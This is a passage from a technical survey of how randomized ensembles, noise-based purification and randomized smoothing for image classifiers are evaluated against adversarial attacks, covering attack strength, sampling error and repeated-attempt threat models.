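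The researchers also tried attacking a single randomly drawn member, and they tried several versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest Euclidean change that causes an error. ARC gave the lowest accuracy at every sampling probability, by about 20 points when the first member's probability was between 0.5 and 0.9.

The weak attack affected the design of the ensemble as well as its score. Like Pinot and colleagues, Dbouk and Shanbhag searched for the sampling probabilities with the highest accuracy under expected-loss PGD, and the search consistently gave the first member a probability of about 0.9. Such a search favours probabilities at which the attack greatly overestimates accuracy. When they repeated the comparison with ARC, the best probability was always 1, which means never using the second member.

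The two-member theorem helps explain this. An attacker can always fool the second member, so randomizing helps only if the share of images on which the attacker can fool either member, but not both at once, is larger than the first member's adversarial accuracy. For the ResNet-20 pair, that share would have to be above roughly 42% of all images.

### Checking the scores against the ceiling

An evaluator could have rejected many of the high scores without ARC. When Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked each member separately, the second member's accuracy fell to zero in all eight combinations. As shown earlier, the adversarial accuracy of a two-member ensemble with such a member cannot exceed 50% or the first member's own accuracy, whichever is higher. The limit is lower when the two members are drawn with probabilities of 90% and 10%.

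The two ceiling columns below are calculated from the members' published accuracies under ARC and do not appear in the 2022 paper. All figures are percentages.

| Data set and norm | Ceiling for any draw | Ceiling for a 90–10 draw | Expected-loss PGD | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, Euclidean | 65.5 | 62.4 | 74.7 | 60.2 |
| SVHN, maximum | 50.0 | 49.2 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 61.1 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 55.4 |
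| CIFAR-10, maximum | 50.0 | 43.9 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100, Euclidean | 50.0 | 35.5 | 41.9 | 28.9 |
| CIFAR-100, maximum | 50.0 | 24.7 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, Euclidean | 50.0 | 46.8 | 49.6 | 42.1 |
| ImageNet, maximum | 50.0 | 26.8 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

Four of the eight scores under expected-loss PGD, including the 61.1% on CIFAR-10, were impossible at any sampling probability. The other four were possible only if the first member's probability was about 0.76 or lower. Dbouk and Shanbhag reported probabilities of about 0.9, so all eight scores were too high.

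One of ARC's scores also fails the check. On SVHN in the maximum norm, the first member's accuracy is 49.01%, so the ensemble's accuracy cannot exceed 50%, yet ARC measured 52.01%. ARC must have missed some perturbations. For a 90–10 draw, its score is at least 2.8 points too high, and correcting it removes nearly all of the ensemble's apparent three-point advantage over the single network.

Carrying out the attack strategy behind the ceiling would certainly lower the SVHN score to 49.2% or less. On the other seven ensembles, ARC's scores were already below the 90–10 ceiling.

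The same arithmetic casts doubt on the original result from 2020. If Pinot and colleagues' second member was as vulnerable as the ones trained in 2022, their 80–20 ensemble's adversarial accuracy could not have exceeded 47.6%, well below the 55% they reported. They could have discovered this with just an ordinary PGD attack on the second member.

The ceiling does not prove that randomizing such a pair is useless. In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag wrote that BAT violates a necessary condition for randomizing to help, that the number of members be at least $1/\eta_1$, where $\eta_1$ is the first member's adversarial risk. The Euclidean ensembles on SVHN and CIFAR-10 do violate it. But the CIFAR-10 network trained for the maximum norm has a risk of 0.576, so $1/\eta_1$ is about 1.7 and two members satisfy the condition, and the evidence against randomizing that pair comes from ARC's measurements.

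### Members trained to fail in different places

In 2022, Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested ensembles from other training methods. One of these, DVERGE, seemed well suited to random selection because it deliberately makes the members different. They separately attacked each of three publicly released ResNet-20 networks trained with DVERGE. Each network was wrong on all the perturbations aimed at it, but right on about 87% of those aimed at another member.

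With equal member probabilities and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the ensemble's accuracy under expected-loss PGD was 43.36%, close to that of a single adversarially trained network. Its accuracy under ARC was 14.88%.

Checking the score against the ceiling would not have exposed this error. If an attacker can always fool each of three members, but perhaps only one at a time, an ensemble that picks a member uniformly at random can still be right up to two-thirds of the time. A score of 43% is well below that limit, so only a better attack could show that it was wrong.

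The 14.88% accuracy also limits how independent the members' weaknesses can be. Any image that at least one member still classifies correctly under attack contributes an accuracy of at least one third, so at least 55% of the images must each have had a perturbation that fooled all three members. Such perturbations were common even though perturbations aimed at one member rarely transferred to another. An attack on one member doesn't search for perturbations that also fool the other two, so a low transfer rate is weak evidence that none exists.

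Dbouk and Shanbhag found the same problem with two other methods. ADP encourages members to differ in the probabilities they give to wrong labels, and TRS encourages them to have different gradients while keeping each network smooth. ARC beat expected-loss PGD on both, by a large margin for TRS. No member was robust to attacks aimed at it.

Results were quite different when every member was robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained eight ResNet-20 networks separately with Euclidean adversarial training, changing only the random initialization. Each had an adversarial accuracy of about 62%. The accuracies measured under expected-loss PGD and ARC differed much less for these networks than for the BAT pairs, and both rose as members were added, but under ARC the gain from using all eight was less than three points. They recommended that future work on randomized ensembles include independently trained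 networks as a baseline.

### A second break without a special attack

Zhang and colleagues, the other group to break BAT in 2022, used the softmax-averaging attack described earlier instead of ARC. In *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, they report that it cut their BAT pair's measured accuracy from 60.7% to 37.4%.

Another warning sign in their results is that perturbations aimed only at the first member lowered the ensemble's accuracy to 54.6%, six points below its accuracy under the attack that Pinot and colleagues had designed for the whole ensemble. When a simpler attack lowers accuracy more than a specialized one, the specialized attack has missed some effective perturbations. An evaluator can make this comparison with very little extra work.

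This break shows that an attack other than ARC can also lower BAT's high scores. Softmax averaging may have succeeded because it gives little weight to members that are already confidently wrong, and BAT's second member is easy to fool.

It is unclear whether ARC would still have found more on the same pair. Zhang and colleagues' 37.4% is lower than the 40.7% that ARC reached on Dbouk and Shanbhag's ResNet-20 pair, but the networks were different, and neither paper ran both attacks on one BAT ensemble. The direct comparison came in 2023, on ensembles whose members were all robust.

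### Training every member to be robust

The main reply in defence of randomized ensembles came in 2023 from Dbouk and Shanbhag, who had earlier broken them. Their method, BARRE (Boosting Algorithm for Robust Randomized Ensembles), adds members one at a time and starts with ordinary adversarial training, as BAT does. Each later member starts as a copy of the previous one and learns from perturbations aimed at the current ensemble, including the new member, whereas BAT aims them only at the first member.

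BARRE also adjusts the sampling probabilities every ten passes through the training data. For ensembles of two or three members, it checks the short list of candidates from the theory, and for larger ensembles it uses the attack-and-reweight procedure.

On CIFAR-10, against perturbations of up to 8/255 in the maximum norm, five ResNet-20 networks trained with BARRE reached 47.35% adversarial accuracy, compared with 41.99% for one adversarially trained network. Clean accuracy also rose, from 73.2% to 76.3%. Each query still ran only one network and took 81 million arithmetic operations. With four networks each, BARRE's randomized ensemble reached 46.44% adversarial accuracy, and an ensemble trained with MRBoost, Zhang and colleagues' method for deterministic ensembles, reached 46.34% but took 324 million operations per query.

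Much of the improvement did not require BARRE. Five independently trained ResNet-20 networks, drawn at random, scored 45.77%. That is 3.8 of the 5.4 points that BARRE gained over a single network. With larger networks the independent baseline came even closer:

| Architecture | Members | One network | Independent members | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 5 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
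| MobileNetV1 | 5 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

The independent ResNet-20 members average 42.1% adversarial accuracy, and the measured matching-penny gap (the ensemble's accuracy minus its members' average) is about 3.7 points. BARRE's members become weaker as the ensemble grows, from 42.0% for the first to 37.0% for the fifth, and average 39.8%. Their gap is about 7.5 points, which more than makes up for their lower average. These gaps are estimates because the attacks used to measure accuracy can miss adversarial perturbations.

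A training method for deterministic ensembles can produce members that are weak alone but correct the others' errors. Such members can hurt a randomized ensemble, which uses only the one member it draws. MRBoost's fifth MobileNetV1 member, for example, had an adversarial accuracy of only 33.4%. When Dbouk and Shanbhag optimized the sampling probabilities, that member's probability fell to zero and the ensemble's adversarial accuracy rose from 48.05% to 48.91%.

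Dbouk and Shanbhag tried training BARRE with ARC, the stronger attack, using two ResNet-20 networks. Clean accuracy was higher, but adversarial accuracy was much lower on the test images, even though it was higher on the training images. They suspected that ARC's perturbations did not generalize well, so BARRE trains with an averaged gradient attack and uses ARC only for evaluation.

### How much the attack still mattered

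The attacks' results differed much less on these ensembles than on BAT pairs, but the gains were also smaller. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared expected-loss PGD, PGD on averaged softmax outputs, ARC, and ARC's random-order variant, ARC-R. Every ensemble used equal sampling probabilities, and all figures are percentages.

| Architecture and training | Averaged losses | Averaged softmax | ARC | ARC-R |
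|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, independent | 49.31 | 49.34 | 46.73 | 45.77 |
| ResNet-20, MRBoost | 49.65 | 49.61 | 47.74 | 46.66 |
| ResNet-20, BARRE | 49.79 | 49.75 | 48.05 | 47.35 |
| MobileNetV1, independent | 52.94 | 52.91 | 50.68 | 49.57 |
| MobileNetV1, MRBoost | 51.19 | 51.02 | 49.37 | 48.05 |
| MobileNetV1, BARRE | 52.16 | 51.94 | 51.16 | 49.91 |
| ResNet-18, independent | 54.50 | 54.49 | 52.42 | 51.43 |
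| ResNet-18, MRBoost | 54.51 | 54.23 | 53.19 | 51.82 |
| ResNet-18, BARRE | 54.52 | 54.07 | 53.62 | 52.13 |

Softmax averaging had been enough to break BAT, but here ARC-R gave scores 1.9 to 3.6 points lower. Randomizing the order in which ARC visits the members alone lowered its scores by 0.7 to 1.5 points. When the members have equal probabilities, a random order removes the bias that the original version introduces by visiting them in the same order every time.

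These differences are large enough to affect comparisons between training methods. Under softmax averaging, independent training beats BARRE for both MobileNetV1 and ResNet-18. Under ARC-R, BARRE leads on both, but by only 0.34 points on MobileNetV1, much less than the effect of reordering ARC's loop. The evidence that BARRE is better than independent training is therefore weak for MobileNetV1 and somewhat better for ResNet-20, where BARRE leads by 1.6 points.

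The advantage over a single network is larger, at 3.4 to 5.4 points, but it also depends on an attack that may miss some perturbations. The ceiling is too high to rule out this error. For the five ResNet-20 members trained with BARRE, the ceiling on adversarial accuracy is 87%, so a score of 47% could be several points too high and still be well below it.

A randomized ensemble is provably at least as robust as its weakest member. Independently trained networks have nearly equal accuracies, so a defender who already has them risks little robustness by choosing among them at random. BARRE is riskier because its later members are weaker. If the matching-penny gap were much smaller than measured, its ensemble could be worse than its first member alone.

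These ARC-R scores date from 2023, before the lattice climber attack, which reduced the accuracy of a five-member ensemble released with the BARRE paper to 3.8 points below what ARC measured. ARC-R would probably have closed part of that gap. If the published ARC-R scores are two or three points too high, the five ResNet-20 networks would keep about half their advantage over a single network, while the larger architectures would lose most of theirs.

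## Evaluations that rely on sampling the defence's randomness

Noise-based defences may rotate each image by a random angle, add fresh noise to it or pass it through an image generator that uses noise. An evaluator has to sample this randomness, which adds sampling error to the attack's own error. Sampling error can make a defence look more or less robust than it is.

### Sampled EOT and its settings

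The usual attack on a noise-based defence is PGD with sampled EOT. At each step it draws the defence's randomness $m$ times, computes a gradient for each draw and moves along the average:

$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\Big(\delta+s\,\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla\ell\big(f_{\theta_j}(x+\delta),y\big)\Big),\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon\Big)$$

Here $\theta_1$ to $\theta_m$ are fresh draws, such as noise vectors, and $f_\theta$ is the network with one draw held fixed. The error in the average gradient shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

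The evaluator has to choose how many steps and restarts to run, how many draws to take per step, and how many draws to use for scoring the final perturbation. Steps, restarts and draws per step multiply, so Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, compare attacks by their total number of gradient computations. These totals grow quickly. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, used 100 steps with 20 draws each against a defence that runs 100 denoising steps each time it processes an image. That makes 200,000 denoising steps per image, not counting the gradient computations, and one experiment on 510 small images took nine days. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) left a competing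 defence out of its adaptive tests because that defence needed three diffusion passes per evaluation.

Defences that need a lot of compute are also tested on fewer images, which makes the scoring noisier. With one draw per image, the bound given earlier implies a standard deviation of at most 0.5 percentage points on 10,000 images, 2.2 points on 510 and 6.5 points on 60. Du and colleagues ran three trials on the same 60 images, scoring each image with a single draw, and measured accuracies of 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%.

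### How sampling distorts a result

If an attack averages the gradient over too few draws per step, it is weaker, and the evaluator overestimates accuracy. Under a maximum-norm constraint, PGD uses only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient. Suppose one coordinate is normally distributed over the draws, with a standard deviation five times its mean. A single draw has the wrong sign 42% of the time, an average of five draws 33%, and an average of twenty 19%. Steps in the wrong direction undo earlier progress, so the attack may stop well short of a perturbation it would otherwise have reached.

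A second distortion, in the other direction, comes from reporting the lowest of several scores. An attack usually produces several candidates, from restarts, different losses or successive steps, and the evaluator keeps the one with the lowest measured accuracy. Suppose that 20 candidates all have a true accuracy of 0.5, and the evaluator scores each with ten draws. The lowest score averages about 0.21, so reporting it understates the accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. With a hundred draws each, the lowest score still averages only about 0.41.

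The evaluator can correct this with little extra computation by choosing a candidate and then scoring it again on fresh draws. The new score averages 0.5 however few draws there are. The candidate has to be chosen before the rescoring, because scoring all 20 again and reporting the lowest new score would repeat the mistake.

Some evaluations also count an image as broken if the defence misclassifies it in any of several runs. A defence that classifies a perturbed image correctly 90% of the time will be correct in all of five runs only 59% of the time. The lower figure is relevant if an attacker can submit an image repeatedly, but the expected accuracy on one query is still 90%.

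A finite ensemble avoids all three distortions. The evaluator can compute the gradient of the expected loss exactly, the lowest score among 20 equally good candidates is still 0.5, and there is no reason to repeat a run to score it. Finding the worst perturbation is still as hard, as the DVERGE ensembles showed. Taking more draws may not solve this problem for noise-based evaluations either. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging gradients over all of a defence's randomness makes EOT attacks ineffective, and their own attack concentrates on the vulnerable draws. ARC avoids the averaged gradient for much the same reason.

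### A four-member ensemble tested by sampling

Sampling can give wrong results even when it is unnecessary. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) puts four small filters in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier and draws one of them for each query. It trains the filters to have gradients that point in different directions, so that averaging the gradients gives an attacker a confused signal. Each filter followed by the classifier is a deterministic member, so the defence is a randomized ensemble with $M=4$.

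Guesmi and Shafique nevertheless attacked it with sampled EOT, and their main adaptive results use five draws per step. In an appendix they varied the number of draws for one of their classifiers, a vision transformer, and measured these accuracies in the maximum norm:

| Perturbation budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% |
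| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

At the two larger budgets, going from five draws to twenty costs the defence 19 points. The main result for this classifier at 4/255 is 56.7%, close to the five-draw figure, so it is probably at least 18 points too high. (The sweep may use a different set of images, since its 82% at the smallest budget is above the 80.5% that the paper gives for clean accuracy.)

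This is probably because five draws often miss at least one of the four filters. If the filters are equally likely, five draws include all four on only 23% of steps, ten draws on 78% and twenty on 99%. Running each filter once per step would give the exact gradient with four gradient computations, one fewer than the main experiments used.

Even that would only be expected-loss PGD, so ARC or the lattice climber would probably lower the accuracy further. The paper also doesn't report each filter's accuracy under an attack aimed at that filter, which an evaluator could use to calculate a ceiling.

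 The paper also omits the accuracy of each filter under an attack aimed at that filter, from which an evaluator could calculate a ceiling.

Guesmi and Shafique checked for misleading gradients. The gradients had reasonable sizes and agreed with direct measurements of how the loss changes, and a plot of the loss, averaged over 128 draws per point, looked smooth. These checks show that the gradients carry information, but the paper's own sweep shows that five draws were not enough to extract it.

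### Stochastic gradients and random pre-processing

Athalye and colleagues named this problem "stochastic gradients" in 2018. A defence that randomizes the image or the network produces a different gradient on every run, so an attack that uses the gradient from a single run may follow noise. The defences they broke with EOT included one that randomly dropped some of the network's activations and another that randomly resized and padded the image.

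Gao and colleagues attacked five defences that earlier studies had broken with EOT, this time using one draw per step, and the lowest success rate was 96.1%. They were testing an assumption researchers had held for several years, that randomness defeats ordinary attacks and that EOT repairs those attacks. The original attack on random resizing used 1,000 steps of 30 draws, or 30,000 gradients per image, and a single-draw attack with 200 steps also succeeded every time. Another evaluation had used 100,000 gradients, with 1,000 draws per step, and a single-draw attack with 40,000 steps succeeded on 98.4% of images.

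Their explanation is that an attack with many small steps already averages over the randomness. The earlier example of a noisy coordinate makes this plausible. If the mean gradient stays the same along the way, 20 steps with one draw each advance on average as far as 3.2 steps in the right direction, while one step with 20 draws uses the same number of gradients and advances 0.63 of a step. Gao and colleagues found that EOT helps only when a defence is sufficiently random. A low number of draws is therefore not a flaw in itself, and an evaluator has to vary both draws and steps to find out whether the attack has enough of each.

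They also asked where the robustness of such defences comes from. In their simplest example, the input is a single number, normally distributed around 1 for one class and around −1 for the other, and the classifier answers according to its sign. The defence adds normal noise with a mean of 1. The classifier can then be retrained to allow for the shift, and the system can take a majority vote over many draws. With a budget of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 for the noise, their formulas give:

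| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, with retraining | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retraining and majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues define robustness as the share of correct answers that survive the attack, shown in the last column. The noise helps by that measure, but the benefit shrinks as retraining and voting make the classifier less sensitive to the noise. They proved that this trade-off always occurs in their setting, and also saw robustness fall in real networks when they fine-tuned them on randomized images. The noise in this example never improves accuracy under attack, which is the measure used for randomized ensembles. It makes the classifier wrong more often before the attack, so there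 are fewer correct answers for the attack to change.

### Re-evaluations of diffusion purification

Diffusion purification is a more elaborate use of noise. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise step by step. The defence adds noise to the incoming image to try to drown out the perturbation, uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The best-known version, DiffPure, appeared in 2022 with a reported adversarial accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

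Computing a gradient through the whole denoising process takes a lot of memory, and DiffPure's original evaluation approximated the gradient with the adjoint method, which depends on a numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead used a process with fewer denoising steps and computed the gradient through it directly. They used 512 images, 200 attack steps and 20 draws per step, and repeated each experiment five times. Du and colleagues later computed the full gradient by storing the intermediate images and recalculating everything else, which keeps memory use constant but doubles the time.

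| Attack on DiffPure | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, adjoint method (Lee and Kim) | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack, shortened process (Lee and Kim) | 63.6% |
| PGD, shortened process (Lee and Kim) | 46.8% |
| Auto-PGD, full gradient (Du and colleagues) | 45.7% |

Other full-gradient evaluations had similar results. *ADBM* (2024) reports an adversarial accuracy for DiffPure of between 42% and 49%, depending on how much noise the defence adds, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also found it less robust than originally claimed. It is somewhat reassuring that several groups' results fall in the same range, but they are all still upper limits from particular attacks.

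Better gradients, rather than the number of draws, caused most of the drop. Averaging more draws makes a gradient estimate more precise but does not correct a gradient that is wrong. Du and colleagues saw the effect of better gradients even more clearly with a defence that purifies images in 1,500 steps of a different generative model. With 20 draws per step, accuracy on a single purification was 44.1% when the attack treated purification as if it left the image unchanged, and 8.4% when the attack used the full gradient.

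Scoring caused errors in the opposite direction. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported 46.9% accuracy for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues ran that attack and scored its saved images on fresh random draws, accuracy was 55.5% with one purification per image. For a second type of diffusion defence, it rose from 54.7% to 64.7%. They warn against counting an attack as successful the first time a random run of the defence fails, because this counts lucky draws as successes, as in the example with 20 candidates. The comparison isn't exact, because the published and new figures may not cover the same images.

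Du and colleagues' headline figure for DiffPure, 42.75%, comes from averaging the outputs of 50 purifications into one prediction, so it describes a system that runs the defence 50 times per query. Averaging favours whichever answer is more common. If an image is classified correctly after 60% of single purifications, a majority vote over 50 is correct about 90% of the time, while for an image at 40% the rate drops to about 10%. Averaging can therefore raise or lower accuracy. Under a Euclidean budget of 0.5, DiffPure scored 70.0% with one purification and 77.7% with 50. The one-purification figures, though noisy, are the relevant ones for the expected accuracy of a single query.

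Researchers have not settled which of these quantities to report, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) calls the treatment of randomness a matter of debate. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, blame both inaccurate gradients and protocols that test a single purification per image. They object to single tests partly because attackers can resubmit an image, a different threat from the one expected accuracy measures.

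Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth, large-scale changes to an image and limits how different it looks instead of bounding a norm. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduces the accuracy of two standard purification defences to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. The result is serious for anyone deploying them, but it is little evidence of their accuracy at 8/255, because the perturbations may exceed that bound.

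### What the standard tools do

AutoAttack is the usual benchmark attack for deterministic classifiers. Its standard version combines four attacks with fixed settings. The version for randomized defences uses only two, both forms of Auto-PGD, with 20 draws per step by default. According to release notes reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, AutoAttack added automatic checks in September 2021 for classifiers that the standard version may not suit, including those with random outputs.

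The randomized version of AutoAttack averages gradients but has judged success on single runs of the defence. A contributor to the project, LYMDLUT (2024), pointed out that this inflates the attack's success rate and proposed scoring each image several times. For example, if a defence were right 90% of the time on every image, whatever the attacker did, AutoAttack would report an accuracy of about 73%, because it counts an image as robust only if the defence is right on the clean image and again after each of the two attacks. In Lee and Kim's experiments, AutoAttack's weak search mattered more than this bias, since it left DiffPure's accuracy 17 points higher than PGD did.

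Default settings can also weaken an evaluation. The version of Auto-PGD in the attack library adversarial-attacks-pytorch takes ten steps by default, with one draw per step. One draw is enough for a deterministic network, but ten single-draw steps are far fewer than Gao and colleagues needed against a noisy defence.

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for adversarial accuracy, avoids the problem by excluding randomized defences. Its rules require a deterministic forward pass, generally nonzero gradients and no optimization loop inside the classifier. A randomized ensemble fails the first condition even though an evaluator could score it exactly, so it can't be listed alongside the adversarially trained networks it competes with.

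Papers on randomized defences therefore have to provide their own evidence. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* for a network of coupled oscillators that start in random states. They report 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack's randomized version with 20 draws. They also ran PGD with five restarts and five draws per step, and accuracy fell from 79.8% with 10 steps to 76.1% with 100. Accuracy was higher, at 81.8%, under an attack that uses no gradients, which they take as a sign that the gradients are informative.

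However, perturbations crafted against an unrelated ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to 70.6%. As with BAT, a simpler attack was more effective than the specialized one, so the headline figure of 76.6% is at least roughly six points too high. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce accuracy further. Their claim to beat earlier randomized defences is even weaker, because it compares the 76.6% with DiffPure's 71.3% under the same tool, and better attacks have since reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 46%.

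The number of draws per step still varies widely. *NADD* (2026) follows Lee and Kim in using 20. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that look at web-shop pages. It uses only two draws per step, but it scores the results on fresh draws and gives intervals. Its adaptive attack lowered the score of a simple noise defence from 39.6% to 12.1% on 60 pages, with an interval of 5% to 20% for the lower figure. The interval covers only sampling error, and an attack with more draws might have found more damaging perturbations.

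In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) lists the belief that a single draw is enough among the field's untested assumptions and calls for at least 50 draws. This recommendation comes from a review of nine sources rather than from new tests of randomized defences, and it would be more useful if it distinguished draws used for scoring from draws used in the attack's gradient steps. One scoring draw per image is already enough to estimate average accuracy on a large test set, and 50 scoring draws do not improve an attack that used too few draws per gradient step.

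### Certificates from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, also relies on sampling but states how likely it is to be wrong. The smoothed classifier returns the label that a network gives most often when normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every input value. If that label has a probability of at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

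$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This holds for any network and against any attack.

To estimate the probability, the evaluator draws noise $n$ times and calculates a lower confidence limit. Talluri's software offers 100 or 1,000 draws and an error probability of 0.01 or 0.001. If all the draws give the same label and the error probability is 0.001, the lower limit with 100 draws is $0.001^{1/100}$, or 0.933, and the certified radius is $1.50\,\sigma$. With 1,000 draws, the radius is $2.46\,\sigma$. Using few draws makes the certificate weaker but no less reliable, whereas an attack that uses few draws makes the defence look better than it is.

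The error probability applies to each image separately, so on 10,000 images, an error probability of 0.001 allows up to ten false certificates on average, and 0.01 allows up to a hundred.

The certificate covers the most common label, but the same mathematics also gives a limit for a defence that adds noise once and returns whatever label comes out. If $A(\delta)$ is its expected accuracy at a perturbation, then

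$$A(\delta)\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(A(0)\big)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example with 100 draws, if the label is correct, the expected accuracy is at least 69% against every perturbation of length $\sigma$, with the same error probability of 0.001. Attacks, by contrast, can only give an upper bound on this accuracy.

For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a Euclidean budget of 1, Guesmi and Shafique report a certified accuracy of 45% for a smoothed classifier and a measured accuracy of 55% for their filters. They caution that the two figures are not equivalent. The smoothed classifier's true accuracy could be well above 45% and the filters' well below 55%, so the ten-point difference doesn't show which defence is more robust.

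## When the attacker may try more than once

Expected accuracy describes a single attempt on each input. A spammer whose message is blocked can send it again, and a randomized defence that classified it correctly the first time may misclassify it the second time.

### The case against randomness

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that defences should avoid randomness whenever possible. Its threat model, the Nag Factor, is named after research on children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. The attacker submits the same input repeatedly, sees only the returned labels and needs one misclassification. The model fits systems where queries are easy to make and carry little risk, while a success is worth a lot.

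If a randomized classifier labels an input correctly with probability $p$ and makes an independent draw for each query, it is right $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer, so repetition gains the attacker nothing. Lucas and colleagues therefore compare each randomized defence with a version that reuses one random seed for every query. As long as the inputs stay the same, the two versions have equal accuracy on the first attempt, averaged over seeds, and the fixed version keeps that accuracy while the random one loses it. (The paper states this for every individual input, but it is true only on average. An unlucky seed can make the fixed version always wrong on an input that the random version usually gets right.)

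They tested the argument on randomized smoothing by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouping the results into votes. The simulated attacker only resubmitted the images unchanged. Under repeated attempts, the random version was less accurate than the fixed one at every vote size they tried, including the original method's 100 copies. Wang and colleagues found a similar loss with DiffPure. On unattacked images, 91.0% of single purifications led to the right label, but only 76.6% of images were classified correctly in all ten attempts.

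The argument overlooks that an attacker who knows the fixed seed can tailor a perturbation to it. Lucas and colleagues tested this with PGD. For smoothing, the fixed and random versions were about equally accurate once each vote used at least five copies. DiffPure's accuracy fell from 88% to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, and was 83% when the defence alternated between two. They concluded that most of the robustness comes from the denoising and not from the randomness. They may be right, but 21 points is a large loss on the first attempt. The attack was also weak, since later attacks reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 46%, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the two versions would compare under a stronger attack. Fixing a seed that the attacker knows also invalidates smoothing's certificate, as the paper acknowledges.

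Fixing a randomized ensemble's seed means always using the same member, which lowers accuracy by the matching-penny gap on average over seeds. For the five ResNet-20 networks trained with BARRE, accuracy would fall from 47.35% to 39.8%, the average of the members, or to 42.0% if the defender kept the best member. Randomizing is therefore better against one attempt, and the remaining question is how many attempts it takes before a fixed member is better.

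To check gradient attacks on deterministic defences, Lucas and colleagues search a grid of points in a one- to six-dimensional slice of the input space. On a defence known to hide its gradients, one run of PGD found 63% of the images that any of their searches had shown to be vulnerable, while the grid found 95%. Noise makes such a search unreliable because the same point can be classified differently on different runs. Finite ensembles don't have this problem, since an evaluator can score each grid point exactly.

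### Accuracy as a function of the number of attempts

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues replied in 2023 that they were interested in expected accuracy, a classifier's long-term average performance. They accept that repeated attempts make it easier to cause a misclassification. The two sides disagree about which quantity matters, but for a finite ensemble an evaluator can calculate both from the same per-input scores.

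Let $L_j$ be the expected accuracy on image $j$ under its worst perturbation. With a fresh draw for every query, the chance of surviving $N$ attempts is $L_j^N$. Switching between perturbations does not help the attacker, because no perturbation leaves an accuracy below $L_j$ on any attempt. The worst perturbation for one attempt is therefore also the worst for ten. Over $n$ images, accuracy after $N$ attempts is

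$$R_N=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}L_j^{\,N}$$

Two defences with the same expected accuracy can have very different values of $R_N$:

| Attempts | Always right on half the inputs, always wrong on the rest | Right half the time on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.1% |

These are the two extremes. If the mean of the $L_j$ is $a$, then $R_N$ always lies between $a^N$ and $a$, and only the individual values can narrow that range. Wang and colleagues' attack on DiffPure at 8/255 left an average accuracy of 42.5%, and 22.7% of images survived ten draws. Had every image been at 42.5%, practically none would have survived. (Both scores keep the lowest result over the attack's steps, so they are probably somewhat too low.)

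$R_N$ is much harder to estimate by sampling than the mean is. Wang and colleagues proved that an unbiased estimate of an image's accuracy after $N$ attempts requires at least $N$ sampled trials. Suppose $N=10$ and the evaluator runs a single trial, which gives a 1 or a 0. Raising either to the tenth power leaves it unchanged, so an image with $L_j=0.5$ would contribute 0.5 on average instead of 0.001. Exact scoring of a finite ensemble avoids this problem for any $N$.

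A weak attack distorts $R_N$ even more than it distorts the mean. In the earlier three-member example, an attack that found only pattern 100 would put the accuracy at 60% instead of 40%. After five attempts, it would put the accuracy at 7.8% instead of 1.0%.

As $N$ grows, accuracy approaches the fraction of images on which no member is vulnerable. A persistent attacker can therefore reduce a randomized ensemble to the accuracy of its weakest member, or lower. For BAT pairs, the limit is zero because an attacker can always fool the second member.

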